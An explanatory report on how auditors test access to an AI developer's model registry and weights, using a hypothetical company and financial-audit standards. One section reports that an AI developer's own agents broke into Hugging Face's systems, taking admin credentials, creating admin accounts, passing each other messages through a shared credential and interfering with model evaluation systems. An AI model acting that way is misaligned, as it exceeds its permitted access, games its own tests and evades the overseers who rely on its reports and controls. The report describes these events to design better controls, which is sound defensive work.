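Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, datasets and small applications known as Spaces. On 31 May 2024, the company disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces and said it suspected that someone had reached some of the secrets stored there, according to BTW Media's *Hugging Face Spaces secrets token rotation accountability*. Developers use these secrets to give an application keys and tokens without writing them into its code.

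Hugging Face revoked the tokens it found among the affected secrets and told their users. It also added a key management service for secrets and removed organisation tokens, which SecurityWeek reports made actions easier to trace and audit. An organisation token has the same weakness as a shared password, because a log of its use doesn't identify a person.

Hugging Face's other main change was to make fine-grained tokens the default. The owner of such a token can choose which repositories it reaches and what it can do there, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*. The company planned to retire its older read and write tokens "in the near future", according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*.

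These measures dealt mostly with users' tokens and couldn't stop users from accidentally publishing them. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens with write access in a public dataset. OpenAI doesn't say whether they were the older type. A fine-grained token would also have worked for whoever found it, though only within the limits its owner had set.

### One connector with too many rights

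The same agents then broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the company knew whose agents they were, reported that the intruder had obtained several credentials used by the company's services.

One of those credentials gave full administrative rights over several clusters, which are groups of computers that run a company's software together. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog's summary of the fuller account that Hugging Face released on 27 July, explains that the credential belonged to a connector shared by the clusters. Hugging Face had mistakenly placed the connector's account in a group with those rights. Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, a post by a company that sells access management software, quotes Hugging Face's description of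 the credential as "cluster-admin everywhere".

OpenAI's narrower report confirms that the agents gained administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a privileged workload in another. The two accounts are compatible because Hugging Face described what the credential allowed, while OpenAI described what it could confirm the agents did. If a credential like this went missing at Ostrey, an auditor would have to start with everything it allowed, then use the logs to find out how much of that happened.

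The US Treasury's incorrect access grant lasted only a couple of days by GAO's dates, but noze says the connector's faulty configuration was years old. The connector presumably worked throughout, because excess rights don't make a program fail. If noze is right about the date, the exposure began years before the known misuse, which lasted only days.

According to OpenAI, the agents gained administrative access across several clusters less than 13 hours after they could first run code on one of Hugging Face's machines. A quarterly review could have helped only by finding the connector's rights beforehand. Monitoring could have helped during the weekend, and several of Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings, but the system didn't raise their priority as it should have. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the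 week.

Sources differ in emphasis on how much of this was avoidable. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, called the attack very sophisticated. noze acknowledges previously unknown software flaws but emphasizes ordinary configuration mistakes more, including the connector's rights and a signing key that the agents could read. This reading is more useful to a company like Ostrey, which can't prevent every unknown flaw but can find out this week which of its accounts have full administrative rights.

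SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws a similar lesson and recommends minimal rights, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine accounts. Short-lived credentials alone would not have been enough, because the agents had the signing key and could make new valid tokens when the old ones expired.

### Write access to the code, and no altered release

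The agents also obtained permission to write to Hugging Face's source code. This would be among the most worrying findings at a model developer, because a person who can change the release code may be able to change the approval rule. According to noze, Hugging Face's later review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes to code), branches or workflow changes. Published packages and container images (bundles of ready-to-run software) matched their expected digests.

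OpenAI's account doesn't quite fit the first of those findings. It describes agents modifying a private code repository, opening a draft proposal for a code change and triggering an automated job. The proposal was never merged into the main code, and no release or production deployment followed. Hugging Face's review may have excluded unmerged proposals, or counted only the branches that still existed afterwards.

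The discrepancy makes little difference to Hugging Face's users, because neither company found that altered code had reached them. But it gives an auditor good reason to ask what a phrase like "no unauthorised changes" covers. At Ostrey, the search should include deleted branches, rejected proposals and any jobs they started, because a job can use the pipeline's credentials even if nobody accepts the code that triggered it.

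The matching digests are stronger evidence if the expected values came from somewhere the agents couldn't edit. noze mentions digests only for packages and container images. Hugging Face's July disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with the platform's public models, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of every file would be. noze adds that no independent forensic report has confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI's report supports parts of it, though OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack.

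Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then sensibly began replacing others as a precaution. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets involved, because the agents had encoded their traffic. A company that replaced only the credentials found in such a search would have left the other three quarters working.

### When an AI agent holds the credentials

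Before OpenAI's agents took anyone else's credentials, they already had one that the company had given to many of its research workloads for a service that supplied software packages. Agents used this shared credential to leave messages for one another, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July, after agents had also used it to become administrators of the service.

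An agent needs tighter limits than an ordinary program with the same task. An auditor can read the pipeline's code and learn roughly what it will do with its rights, but an agent chooses its own steps, so it is safest to assume that it might use any right it has. If Ostrey asks an agent to test new model versions, the agent needs to read the weights and write a report. It doesn't need to move an alias, and withholding that permission is safer than instructing the agent not to use it.

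The agent also needs its own identity. Suppose Mara lets an agent collect test results through her account. Her account can sign approvals, so the agent can too, and the registry would show Mara's name whichever of them signed. If the agent had its own identity, the registry would show what the agent did, and Ostrey could also record who started the agent and for what task.

Someone has to answer for the identity an agent uses. The person who runs the agent could reasonably be its owner, but whoever is responsible for the system it will reach should approve its access. An engineer who wants faster testing is badly placed to decide alone whether an agent should have write access to the weight store. The owner should also be able to stop the agent, which requires someone to be available while it runs.

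Periodic reviews are nearly useless for agents that exist for an hour. Ostrey might start 500 of them between two quarterly reviews and have none running on the day of either review. It would make more sense to review the template that sets each new agent's rights, and to have those rights expire when the task ends. A reviewer could then check a sample of the 500 to confirm that they received only the rights the template allowed.

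Agents can also create new identities. After the July incident, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. None of these would have had a request form or a human owner, so an auditor who started from approved requests would have missed them all. An agent that can create accounts should count as having every right it could give to a new account.

Ostrey might eventually want agents to sign approvals. Two agents with separate accounts would technically satisfy its rule requiring two different approvers. But if both run on the same model, they may overlook the same fault, and if one engineer controls both, that engineer effectively supplies both signatures. An agent shouldn't approve a release its owner prepared, for the same reason the owner shouldn't.

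Even human approvers depend on test results, which another person or program may be able to change. OpenAI reported that on 19 July its agents interfered with automated systems for evaluating models, though Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI Agents* (2026) adds that this did not ultimately affect the records those systems reviewed. An agent under test at Ostrey should have no credential for the program that scores it or for the place where approvers read the score. This matters more in a registry where a good score sets the approval status automatically.

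Official guidance on agents' access is at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The proposed project would demonstrate possible answers with commercially available technology and produce a practical guide (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). In a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, co-author Galluzzo (2026) said the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses.

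A company can't comply with a set of questions, so an auditor will have to use general rules such as AC-2 for now. A review interval that suits employees will be too long for most agents.

OpenAI's response relies partly on monitoring. It is extending software that reads its models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after that software detects something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. That could limit a break-in that unfolds over a weekend, but an agent with permission to move Ostrey's production alias could take only a second or two to change what every customer gets.

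## How does an auditor test access to the registry and the weights?

An auditor tests each of Ostrey's access controls in two ways, and a control can fail on either. The test of design effectiveness is whether the control would work if everyone followed it. The test of operating effectiveness is whether everyone did follow it all year.

Suppose Ostrey reviews access every quarter, always on time, but takes the list of identities from its release policy. The list covers ten identities and leaves out the other 21. This is a failure of design, because the review would miss those 21 even if the reviewers made no mistakes. Ostrey's leaver process might be well designed but fail in operation, for example if the person who runs it goes on holiday in August and nobody closes the accounts of two people who leave that month.

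The methods for testing both come from other kinds of audit. The PCAOB writes standards for audits of companies' finances. GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), or FISCAM, which replaced the 2024 edition in June 2026, is for audits of US government bodies and of organisations that handle information for them. Both editions also cover implementation, meaning whether a control exists and is in use. Ostrey would fail that test if it had a written procedure for comparing accounts with the staff list every night but nobody had switched on the program that does it.

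An auditor of a model registry applies these rules by analogy. The methods suit a registry well, but the tolerances for error are more doubtful, because a financial auditor can accept a few wrong payments among thousands, whereas one wrong release may reach every user.

### Design first, then the whole year

An auditor can usually test design with a walkthrough, according to the PCAOB. The auditor follows one case from beginning to end, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks questions at each step. At Ostrey, the auditor might follow one engineer's access to the weight store from the manager's request to the latest review. Good questions go beyond that one case. For example, the auditor might ask who approves a request when the owner is away.

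The auditor tests a control's design first, because there is little point in checking a year of signatures on access reviews if the reviewers were given the wrong list. GAO also lets auditors begin with general controls, such as access controls. If those seem likely to be ineffective, the auditor may skip further tests of the automated controls that depend on them.

How long a period an auditor must test a control over depends on what the evidence is for. For an opinion on a company's controls at year-end, the PCAOB accepts evidence from less than the full year. An auditor who wants to rely on a control when checking the year's figures needs evidence for the whole period of reliance. If Ostrey tidied up its access in November, its controls might be sound on 31 December, but the auditor still couldn't rely on them for the approvals from March.

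A year without a bad release doesn't show that the controls worked. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer its effectiveness from a lack of errors. It ranks the usual tests from weakest to strongest: asking people (which is never enough on its own), watching them, inspecting records, and independently repeating the control.

### Getting the list from the systems

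The auditor starts with exports from the registry, the weight store, the pipeline and the serving system, plus the access settings of the cloud platform they run on.

Ideally, the auditor runs the queries, or at least watches an administrator run them. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* treats evidence that an auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. If Ostrey supplies the file, the auditor has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls over them, and judge whether the file is detailed enough. A "role" column isn't detailed enough if it doesn't show who can move the production alias.

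Exports can mislead because of what the query leaves out. Frazier & Deeter's *8 Steps to Implementing Streamlined, Audit-Ready User Access Reviews*, a guide from an accounting firm, advises companies to explain any exclusions and, if the report is automated, to keep evidence that nobody has modified the query. Even an exclusion that sounds harmless, such as dropping accounts with no sign-in for 60 days, may remove Ostrey's emergency accounts from the export.

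Logs from a cloud provider need similar care if Ostrey receives them first and then gives them to the auditor. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to evaluate electronic information that a company received from outside and then gave to them. The auditor has to learn where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed it or the controls over it. An auditor with read-only access to the provider's own logs would avoid much of this work.

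An export also shows access rights on only one day. To cover the year, the auditor can take an export from January, add every identity that gained access according to the permission logs, subtract every one that lost it, and compare the result with today's export. If the January list had 29 identities and the logs show nine additions and seven removals, today's list should have 31. If it has 33, at least two identities gained access without the logs recording it. The comparison would not reveal an account that someone added and then deleted if neither change reached the logs.

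### Proving the list complete

Checking the entries on a list can't reveal a missing one. For this reason, under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor looking for items omitted from a financial account has to select from a source that includes them.

At Ostrey, activity logs are one such source. The auditor can use them to identify every account that wrote to the weight store or delivered files to the serving system during the year, then check whether each one is on the list. The auditor should also be able to find the emergency accounts through the safe's record and the pipeline's service accounts in its configuration.

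Another good test is to plant an account. Ostrey creates a harmless account and puts it in a group nested inside a second group that can write to an empty folder. The auditor then runs the export again. If the new account doesn't appear with write access to the folder, the export doesn't show effective access, and real people may be missing for the same reason.

Activity logs don't show accounts that nobody used all year, and an export from the central directory doesn't include local logins on serving machines. The auditor therefore also needs an export of local accounts from each machine and database that could affect a release.

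### Comparing the list with personnel records

Of Ostrey's 31 identities, 24 are accounts of named people. For each one, the auditor checks that the person still works at Ostrey, that their current job needs the access, and that someone approved it before an administrator granted it. The auditor would find that Mara, the approver who moved to the model training team, no longer has a job that fits her right to approve.

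GAO's test for leavers compares a system-generated list of enabled accounts with a list of people who recently left. This finds accounts that are still open, but it can miss those the company closed late. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reports that an inspector general's audit of FEMA, the US disaster agency, found 263 accounts that the agency had not promptly disabled. Automated backup controls eventually disabled 214 of them, for example after a change in the person's pay status.

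Comparing the date each of those 214 accounts closed with the person's last working day would have shown that FEMA's leaver process didn't work. An auditor who checked only whether the accounts were open might have concluded that it did. The personnel list can also be incomplete, because contractors may be on an agency's payroll instead of Ostrey's.

### Inspecting the settings

The auditor next reads the settings that the approval rule depends on: the required number of signatures, the list of approvers, the protection on the production alias, the default permissions, and the conditions under which a job can obtain release rights. GAO suggests using audit software to check for common vendor-supplied passwords, which would catch an MLflow server that still has the administrator password from the manual.

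Inspection gives good evidence of how a system is configured, as long as the auditor is looking at the right system. A screenshot without an address or a date could come from the test environment. The auditor also has to confirm that the pipeline reads the setting shown on the screen.

The bigger problem is that someone may have changed a setting and restored it before the auditor arrived, so the auditor needs the history of each setting, preferably from a copy that Ostrey's administrators can't edit. If a product keeps no history, the auditor can confirm its settings only for the day of the inspection.

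### Trying what should be impossible

In a test environment, with a harmless model, the auditor can attempt what the controls should prevent:

- approving a version from an ordinary engineer's account;
- signing a version twice, from two accounts that belong to the same approver;
- adding a name to the list of approvers from an approver's account;
- overwriting the files of an approved version;
- pointing the production alias at an unapproved version;
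- giving files to the serving system without using the pipeline.

Each attempt should fail, and a log should record which account made it. The auditor should also carry out one permitted release, because every attempt will fail if the test system's network connection is broken.

These trials produce some of the strongest evidence available, but only about the environment where they take place. Test environments are often newer and tidier than production, so the auditor should compare the code, roles and settings of the two before drawing conclusions about production. The test account also needs realistic rights, so it makes sense to copy a real engineer's group memberships. A new account may fail to overwrite a file that a long-serving engineer could replace through an old group membership.

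The auditor already knows from the list of effective access that Ostrey's cloud administrator could probably get past most of these barriers. For that account, a more useful test is whether the log recorded the attempt and whether anyone read the entry.

### Repeating an access review

The auditor repeats the access review, because a signature doesn't show whether the reviewer made good decisions. The auditor takes the list the reviewer used, gathers the facts about each person's job at the time, decides each case independently and compares the results with the reviewer's decisions. For each removal, the auditor then checks a later export to confirm that the access is gone.

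For a control that operates quarterly, GAO suggests testing two of the four occasions. The auditor may have to test every occasion of a control that operates only once or twice a year, such as periodic access reviews, which GAO gives as an example. A developer that reviews access every six months should therefore expect questions about both reviews.

The auditor can also be wrong, especially about what a job required nine months ago, and so should ask the reviewer about any disagreement before recording an error. The auditor should also check the reviewer's list against the system exports from the same date.

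Ostrey could test its reviewers more directly by planting five dummy accounts with obviously unsuitable rights to an empty folder. Missing three would be a bad sign. Finding all five doesn't prove that a reviewer is reliable, because one who catches 70% of mistakes would still find all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

### Examining emergency uses and machine credentials

GAO's steps for testing emergency access include watching someone obtain it and inspecting records for a selection of uses. Ostrey had only 11 emergency sign-ins in the year, so the auditor can examine them all, starting from the system's logs. The auditor should check when each review was written, since a reviewer may have written some only after hearing about the audit. The auditor also has to search separately for overrides that don't need an emergency account.

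The auditor should count the credentials for service accounts as well as the accounts themselves. Ostrey's five service accounts might have eight working keys between them, perhaps because someone rotated a key and never cancelled the old one. The auditor needs to know when each key was created and last used, what rights it carries and who can read it. The auditor should check unused keys too, because a key that nobody has used for a year still works.

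Some keys won't be in the secrets manager. GAO's steps include inspecting programs or their source code for embedded passwords and asking for a complete list of approved exceptions. A search of Ostrey's current code could miss a key that remains only in an earlier version, so the search should cover the code's history. It should also cover job logs and shared settings. An automated search may recognise only certain key formats, so a clean result doesn't prove that no keys are there.

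### How many items to test

Suppose Ostrey made 600 access grants across the whole company last year and 8% of them were improper. If the auditor examines 25 at random, the chance of finding nothing wrong is about 12%:

(1 − 0.08)²⁵ ≈ 0.124

With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 0.7%. The formula treats each selection as independent, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the total. It gives these chances of seeing no improper grant at all:

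| Share of grants that are improper | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 2% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 8% | 12% | 0.7% |

A clean sample of 60 is therefore good evidence against an 8% error rate but poor evidence against a 1% rate. The PCAOB uses the same sample size in an example where the auditor will tolerate a deviation rate of up to 5%. The auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low if none of the 60 items deviates, and too high if two or more do. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation, which calls for judgement.

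The calculation is correct only if the auditor recognises every improper grant in the sample. If the auditor recognises only three out of four, an 8% error rate looks like 6%, and the chance that a sample of 25 appears clean rises from 12% to 21%.

The sample also has to be random and come from the whole year. Picking out suspicious grants is often a good way to find problems, but the PCAOB doesn't allow auditors to project the results to the grants they didn't pick. If Ostrey can't find the request behind a selected grant, and no other procedure can show whether the grant was proper, the auditor should ordinarily count it as a deviation.

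Even so, testing all 31 of Ostrey's identities is better than sampling them. If exactly one has improper access, a random sample of 25 misses it 19% of the time (6/31), and checking the other six removes that risk. One identity with improper access may be enough to release a bad model, so estimating the error rate is of little use. The PCAOB gives a small number of high-value items as an example of when to test everything. It also says that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties.

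The same reasoning applies to the year's 24 releases. GAO suggests testing three to eight items, alongside other evidence, for a control that operates twice a month. A sample of eight would miss a single bad release two thirds of the time. Tracing all 24 from the serving system's records back to the signatures would take perhaps a few days, which seems worth it.

### Reusing last year's tests

The PCAOB's standard may spare Ostrey's auditor from repeating last year's trials of the two-signature rule, but not from testing access again.

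The auditor decides whether to reuse those trials by considering how stable the application is, whether the control can be matched to a particular program, and whether there is a reliable report of when the programs in use were compiled. For Ostrey's pipeline, a digest of the running code could serve the same purpose as a compilation date. If it matches the digest from last year's test, the code is the same, but the auditor has to check the approver list and other settings separately.

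Even an unchanged control needs to be retested after a while, because the business around it may change. The PCAOB gives the example of a control designed for a file that holds only positive amounts, which stops being effective once negative amounts appear. Similarly, Ostrey's rule might depend on each approver's account belonging to one person. If Ostrey let AI agents sign approvals, two signatures might no longer show that two people had approved, even if the code stayed the same.

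The PCAOB also asks auditors to vary their tests from year to year. If Ostrey knows that the auditor exports the access list every December, somebody may remove inappropriate access in November. An auditor who tests in September has to decide what further evidence to collect for the remaining months, based on the risk associated with the control and any significant changes since the test.

### Why a SOC 2 report may not cover the registry

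In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls over matters such as security, usually for the company's customers. Ostrey might offer its own SOC 2 report to show that it manages access well.

The report covers the system that Ostrey's management chose to describe. Management might describe the platform where customers use the models and leave out the registry as an internal tool. The accounting firm could then test access to the platform thoroughly without ever examining the registry. Schellman, a firm that carries out such examinations, recommends that access reviews include full lists of privileges for all systems "in scope", so a review that follows this advice can still omit a system that is out of scope.

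Even when the registry is in scope, an auditor may test few or none of its access grants. According to the audit firm Linford & Co, auditors use sampling when they test controls in SOC 2 examinations. If 12 of Ostrey's 600 grants concerned the registry, a random sample of 25 would include none of them about 60% of the time. The auditor could then truthfully report no exceptions in the test of access grants without having examined any for the registry.

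The PCAOB and GAO have rules for relying on another auditor's report about a service provider. The rules concern reports on financial controls, but the same checks make sense for reports on access to a registry and weights. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider the period of the tests, the applications and controls covered, and the results. GAO distinguishes a type 1 report, which covers the design of controls at one point in time, from a type 2 report, which also covers their operation over a period. An auditor needs a type 2 report for evidence that the controls operated.

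A report from Ostrey's registry software vendor may show that the vendor controls its own staff well, but the vendor can assume that each customer manages its own users. GAO requires the auditor to test those customer controls separately. At Ostrey, they would include deciding who can move an alias. The vendor's report may also exclude a subcontractor, such as the cloud company that stores the weights. If the subcontractor's services matter to the audit, GAO requires the auditor to apply the same procedures to them.

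A SOC 2 report can still save work if it covers Ostrey's central directory for the months being audited, because it may support the tests of how quickly Ostrey disables leavers' accounts there. The auditor should check whether the report's system description and list of tests cover the registry, the weight store, the pipeline and the serving system. For any that are missing, the auditor can test the controls directly or ask the accounting firm to do additional work.

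## Which access findings undermine reliance on the registry's approvals?

Ostrey's auditor finishes the tests with a list of access problems. Some are harmless, but others mean that nobody should trust the registry's approvals without further evidence. Financial auditors make the same distinction when a company's IT controls fail, and much of their method also works for a model registry.

### From a failed control to a wrong result

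The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2008) is a guide for companies that must assess their financial controls under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It deals with an awkward feature of IT general controls, which is that their failure never puts a wrong number in the accounts directly. A former employee's open account doesn't change a company's reported revenue. It can do so only through a series of events, which the guide calls the reliance chain:

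1. A control fails. For example, nobody closes the former employee's account.
2. As a result, perhaps together with other failures, the company misses a control objective, such as letting only authorised people change its accounting software.
3. The company can then no longer be sure that an automated control in that software, such as the three-way match, works as designed.
4. An error that the match should have stopped reaches the accounts.

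The failure is a material weakness, the most serious grade, only if every link has at least a "reasonable possibility" of occurring and the resulting error could be material, meaning large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. A reasonable possibility is more than remote but can be well short of likely. A less severe failure is a significant deficiency if the board's audit committee ought to know about it, and otherwise a control deficiency.

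The guide's ten steps follow the chain from the failed control to the accounts. The four assumptions behind Ostrey's approval rule can serve as its control objectives: only approvers can create approvals, the files don't change after signing, nobody can change the rule unnoticed, and there is no other route to users.

| Step | What the assessor does | Equivalent at Ostrey |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm that the control failed and the problem wasn't an isolated slip | Was one late removal of access a slip, or does the leaver process not work? |
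| 2 | Identify the objectives that the control supports | Which of the four assumptions does it protect? |
| 3 | Decide whether the company achieved those objectives anyway | Did another control keep the assumption true? |
| 4 | Identify the important applications that depend on the objectives | Which systems and which models does the failure affect? |
| 5 | Consider whether normal operations would reveal the problem | Would staff notice during ordinary work? |
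| 6 | Identify the automated controls and reports at risk | Does the two-signature rule depend on this assumption? |
| 7 | Consider whether these could fail without anyone noticing | Could a version get past the rule unnoticed? |
| 8 | Consider whether a material error could follow, given all other controls | Could users get a model that never met its release conditions? |
| 9 | If not, decide whether the audit committee should still know | Should Ostrey's board hear about it? |
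| 10 | Consider all the failures together, as a reasonable person would | Would a sensible outsider still trust the approvals? |

The assessment can end at step 1 or step 3 if the control or the objective is sound. At steps 5 and 7, the assessor can grade the problem as only a control deficiency and skip to step 10.

A company that wants a good result has a reason to call a failure minor. The Institute of Internal Auditors therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who does so. The assessor starts by presuming that a failed key control is likely to be a material weakness, because the company chose its key controls as the ones it needed to stop material errors. A manager at Ostrey who says that an open account was harmless would have to show why.

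Ostrey has two approvers because one might miss a fault, so redefining the control to require only one would not resolve a release with only one genuine signature. Step 1 leaves room to argue otherwise. In one of the guide's examples, a company's procedure calls for approval by two levels of management, and a tester finds one missing. The company may redefine the control to require only one approval if that is enough to achieve the objective. But the PCAOB lets auditors skip tests of redundant controls except where "redundancy is itself a control objective", as it is at Ostrey.

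The guide words the test in step 5 in two ways, which can lead to different results. In the overview, the test is whether there is a reasonable possibility that normal operations *would* detect the failure. In the detailed instructions, it is whether there is a reasonable possibility that they would *not* detect the harm. If Ostrey's staff have an even chance of noticing a swapped model, the company could call the failure minor under the first wording but not under the second. The second wording is better because it fits the burden of proof.

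### How financial auditors grade a failure

The PCAOB's AS 2201 uses the same two tests, the possibility of an error and its size. Severity doesn't depend on whether an error has occurred, and the auditor can judge the possibility without estimating a percentage. Several minor failures that affect the same account may add up to a material weakness. A compensating control, which covers the risk left by a failed one, counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. The auditor also has to consider whether prudent officials would be satisfied with this level of assurance in their own affairs.

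In some respects the PCAOB is more lenient than the Institute of Internal Auditors. It accepts that a control can be effective without working every time, and it doesn't presume that a failure is serious. However, concluding that a control doesn't work generally takes less evidence than concluding that it does. A company that can't explain a failure is therefore likely to get a similar result under either approach.

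According to KPMG's guidance, a failure in a general IT control is generally as severe as the combined failures it causes in the controls that depend on it. If no other general control covers the same risk, those dependent controls count as deficient too.

KPMG also considers how close the failure is to the data. It regards failures in the application and the database as more likely to cause errors than failures in the operating system, because controls in the upper layers may catch problems that get through the lower ones. This could mislead an auditor at Ostrey, because someone with operating system rights on a serving machine can load a model without using the registry application or its database.

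The Institute of Internal Auditors and KPMG also differ on whether a failure on one system counts against others. The Institute allows the same objective to fail on some servers and succeed on others. According to KPMG, a company that tests one control as a single population across several systems has to count any deviation against all of them. If Ostrey tests its leaver process this way, a failure to remove a leaver's access to the weight store also counts against the registry.

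### Replacing the misstatement with a bad release

At Ostrey, an access control failure can result in users getting a model that never met its release conditions. The failure makes one of the four assumptions false, so the approval rule lets through a version it should have stopped, and the serving system loads it.

The first weakness in the analogy is that bad releases, unlike financial errors, don't have sizes that can be added together. In one of KPMG's examples, a company has three control failures affecting income tax, each of which could cause an error about half as large as a material one, so together they exceed the threshold. Ostrey has to decide in advance which models matter, and for those it makes sense to treat any unapproved release as material. The auditor's decision then depends almost entirely on how likely such a release is.

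Timing is a bigger problem. A model reaches users as soon as the serving system loads it, so a monthly review of the logs comes too late to protect them. With financial accounts, a company usually has some weeks between the end of a quarter and publication, when a review can still catch an error. The log review may still show whether last month's approvals were genuine, so an auditor may be able to rely on Ostrey's past releases while doubting that the rule would stop a bad one in future.

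Financial methods also tend to treat failures as accidents. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives the example of two unrelated controls, each with a 10% chance of causing a $1 million error. The chance of both errors occurring is 1%, though it could be much higher if the controls are related. Multiplying the probabilities suits honest mistakes, but a person who wants to release a bad model would look for two weaknesses that work well together, so the auditor shouldn't rely on a small combined probability.

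### Access held and access used at xAI

Two incidents in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show the difference between having access and using it. Both involved the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is the written instructions that a developer gives a model along with each user's question. Changing it can alter every user's answers without changing the weights.

In February, X users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out. A former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review, according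 to VentureBeat.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. It said its review process "was circumvented" but didn't explain how. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee. xAI promised to add further checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the prompts on GitHub.

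In January 2025, at least one xAI employee could presumably already change the live prompt alone. An auditor visiting then would have found that nobody had misused this access, and the record of past changes might have looked perfect, but somebody misused it a month later.

Reversing the February change corrected the prompt, but it didn't stop someone from making another unreviewed change in May. The two people may have used different routes, but xAI hasn't published enough detail to tell. Still, the Institute of Internal Auditors treats earlier failures that nobody caught promptly as a sign of higher risk, and the May change was the second unauthorised one in three months.

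Babuschkin said after the February incident that "the system is working as it should". He had some basis for this, because xAI had left the prompt open for users to read and they found the problem. But those users were outside the company and had already been using the altered chatbot. KPMG makes a similar distinction in financial reporting, where an error that managers catch before they finish their own checks suggests that the controls work, while one that the external auditor finds usually points to a failed control.

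Both changes to Grok were also easy to spot, one because anyone could read the instruction and the other because the answers were so odd. If someone at Ostrey replaced a model with one that gave slightly worse medical advice, users might not notice for months.

### Does unused access defeat reliance?

One view is that an auditor can't rely on the approvals if anyone had access they shouldn't have had, even if they never used it. The PCAOB's rule on severity tends to support this view, because it concerns what could happen. KPMG describes a company that tripled in size in three years without hiring enough accountants. Its managers decided that this wasn't a material weakness, partly because nobody had found any errors. Material errors were later found, and the company had to restate its accounts. KPMG thinks the managers were wrong from the start, because the lack of known errors was little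 evidence of how large an error could be.

The opposite view is that an auditor of past releases needs to know whether the year's 24 approvals were genuine. If an engineer could have replaced a file but didn't, the approvals are as good as they would have been without that access. A strict rule would also make reliance nearly impossible if excess access is as common as the specialists in Baumer and colleagues' study estimated.

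KPMG gives an example that supports this second view. Some software developers can put changes directly into a company's live application, though their jobs don't require that access. The managers inspect the application's change logs for the whole period. If the logs are complete and accurate and show that the developers changed nothing, this may support continued reliance on the automated controls, although the access control itself is still deficient.

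This seems to conflict with the rule that severity doesn't depend on actual harm, but the two are consistent if the log inspection counts as a control that would have revealed any misuse. That would also explain why KPMG requires managers to inspect the logs promptly, document the inspection and treat it as part of their own controls. An inspection made only because the external auditor found the problem doesn't count, since it gives no reason to think that managers would have caught a misuse themselves.

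The more convincing position is that an auditor can't rely on the registry's approvals until someone shows that the access wasn't used. A lack of reported problems doesn't show this, and neither does a log that the person with the access could edit. The auditor can also examine the logs and may conclude that past releases were sound, but this doesn't improve Ostrey's controls for the next release.

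### Six findings at Ostrey

Suppose the auditor finds six problems. At two releases a month, the periods involved cover very different numbers of releases.

| Finding | What the access allowed | How long | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A departed approver is still on the approvers' list | Signing versions | 3 months | 6 |
| An engineer who changed teams kept write access to the weight store | Replacing approved files | 5 months | 10 |
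| 40 engineers can read the pipeline's key | Giving any file to the serving system | 7 months | 14 |
| Nobody reviewed one of four uses of a break-glass account | Overriding the normal restrictions | 35 minutes | 0 |
| Access reviews left out all five service accounts | Whatever each account can do | 12 months | 24 |
| A registry administrator can join the approvers and delete the registry's logs | Creating approvals and removing the evidence | 12 months | 24 |

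The departed approver's remaining right to sign is the least serious of the six findings, though it looks alarming on an access list. Taken alone, it doesn't prevent reliance on the registry's approvals. Ostrey disabled the account in its central directory on the approver's last day and cancelled every token, and the registry has no local login for this person. The leaver process failed to remove the right to sign, but it kept the assumption true by leaving the approver no way to use that right. A signature dated after the departure would also stand out, and it would need a second approver's signature to release anything.

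The conclusion would change if a token still worked, because the approver could have signed from home for three months. A colleague might have added the second signature without realising that the first signatory had left. The auditor therefore needs proof that the login and tokens no longer worked, not just an assurance that the person "no longer has access".

The engineer who changed teams could have replaced a model's files after the approvers signed. Ostrey's pipeline doesn't check the files against a digest before it loads them, and no other control would have stopped the altered release. However, the weight store logs every write under the account that made it, and neither she nor the registry's administrators can edit those logs. The logs show no writes from her account in the five months. If they are complete, the auditor can conclude that she didn't tamper with any of the ten releases.

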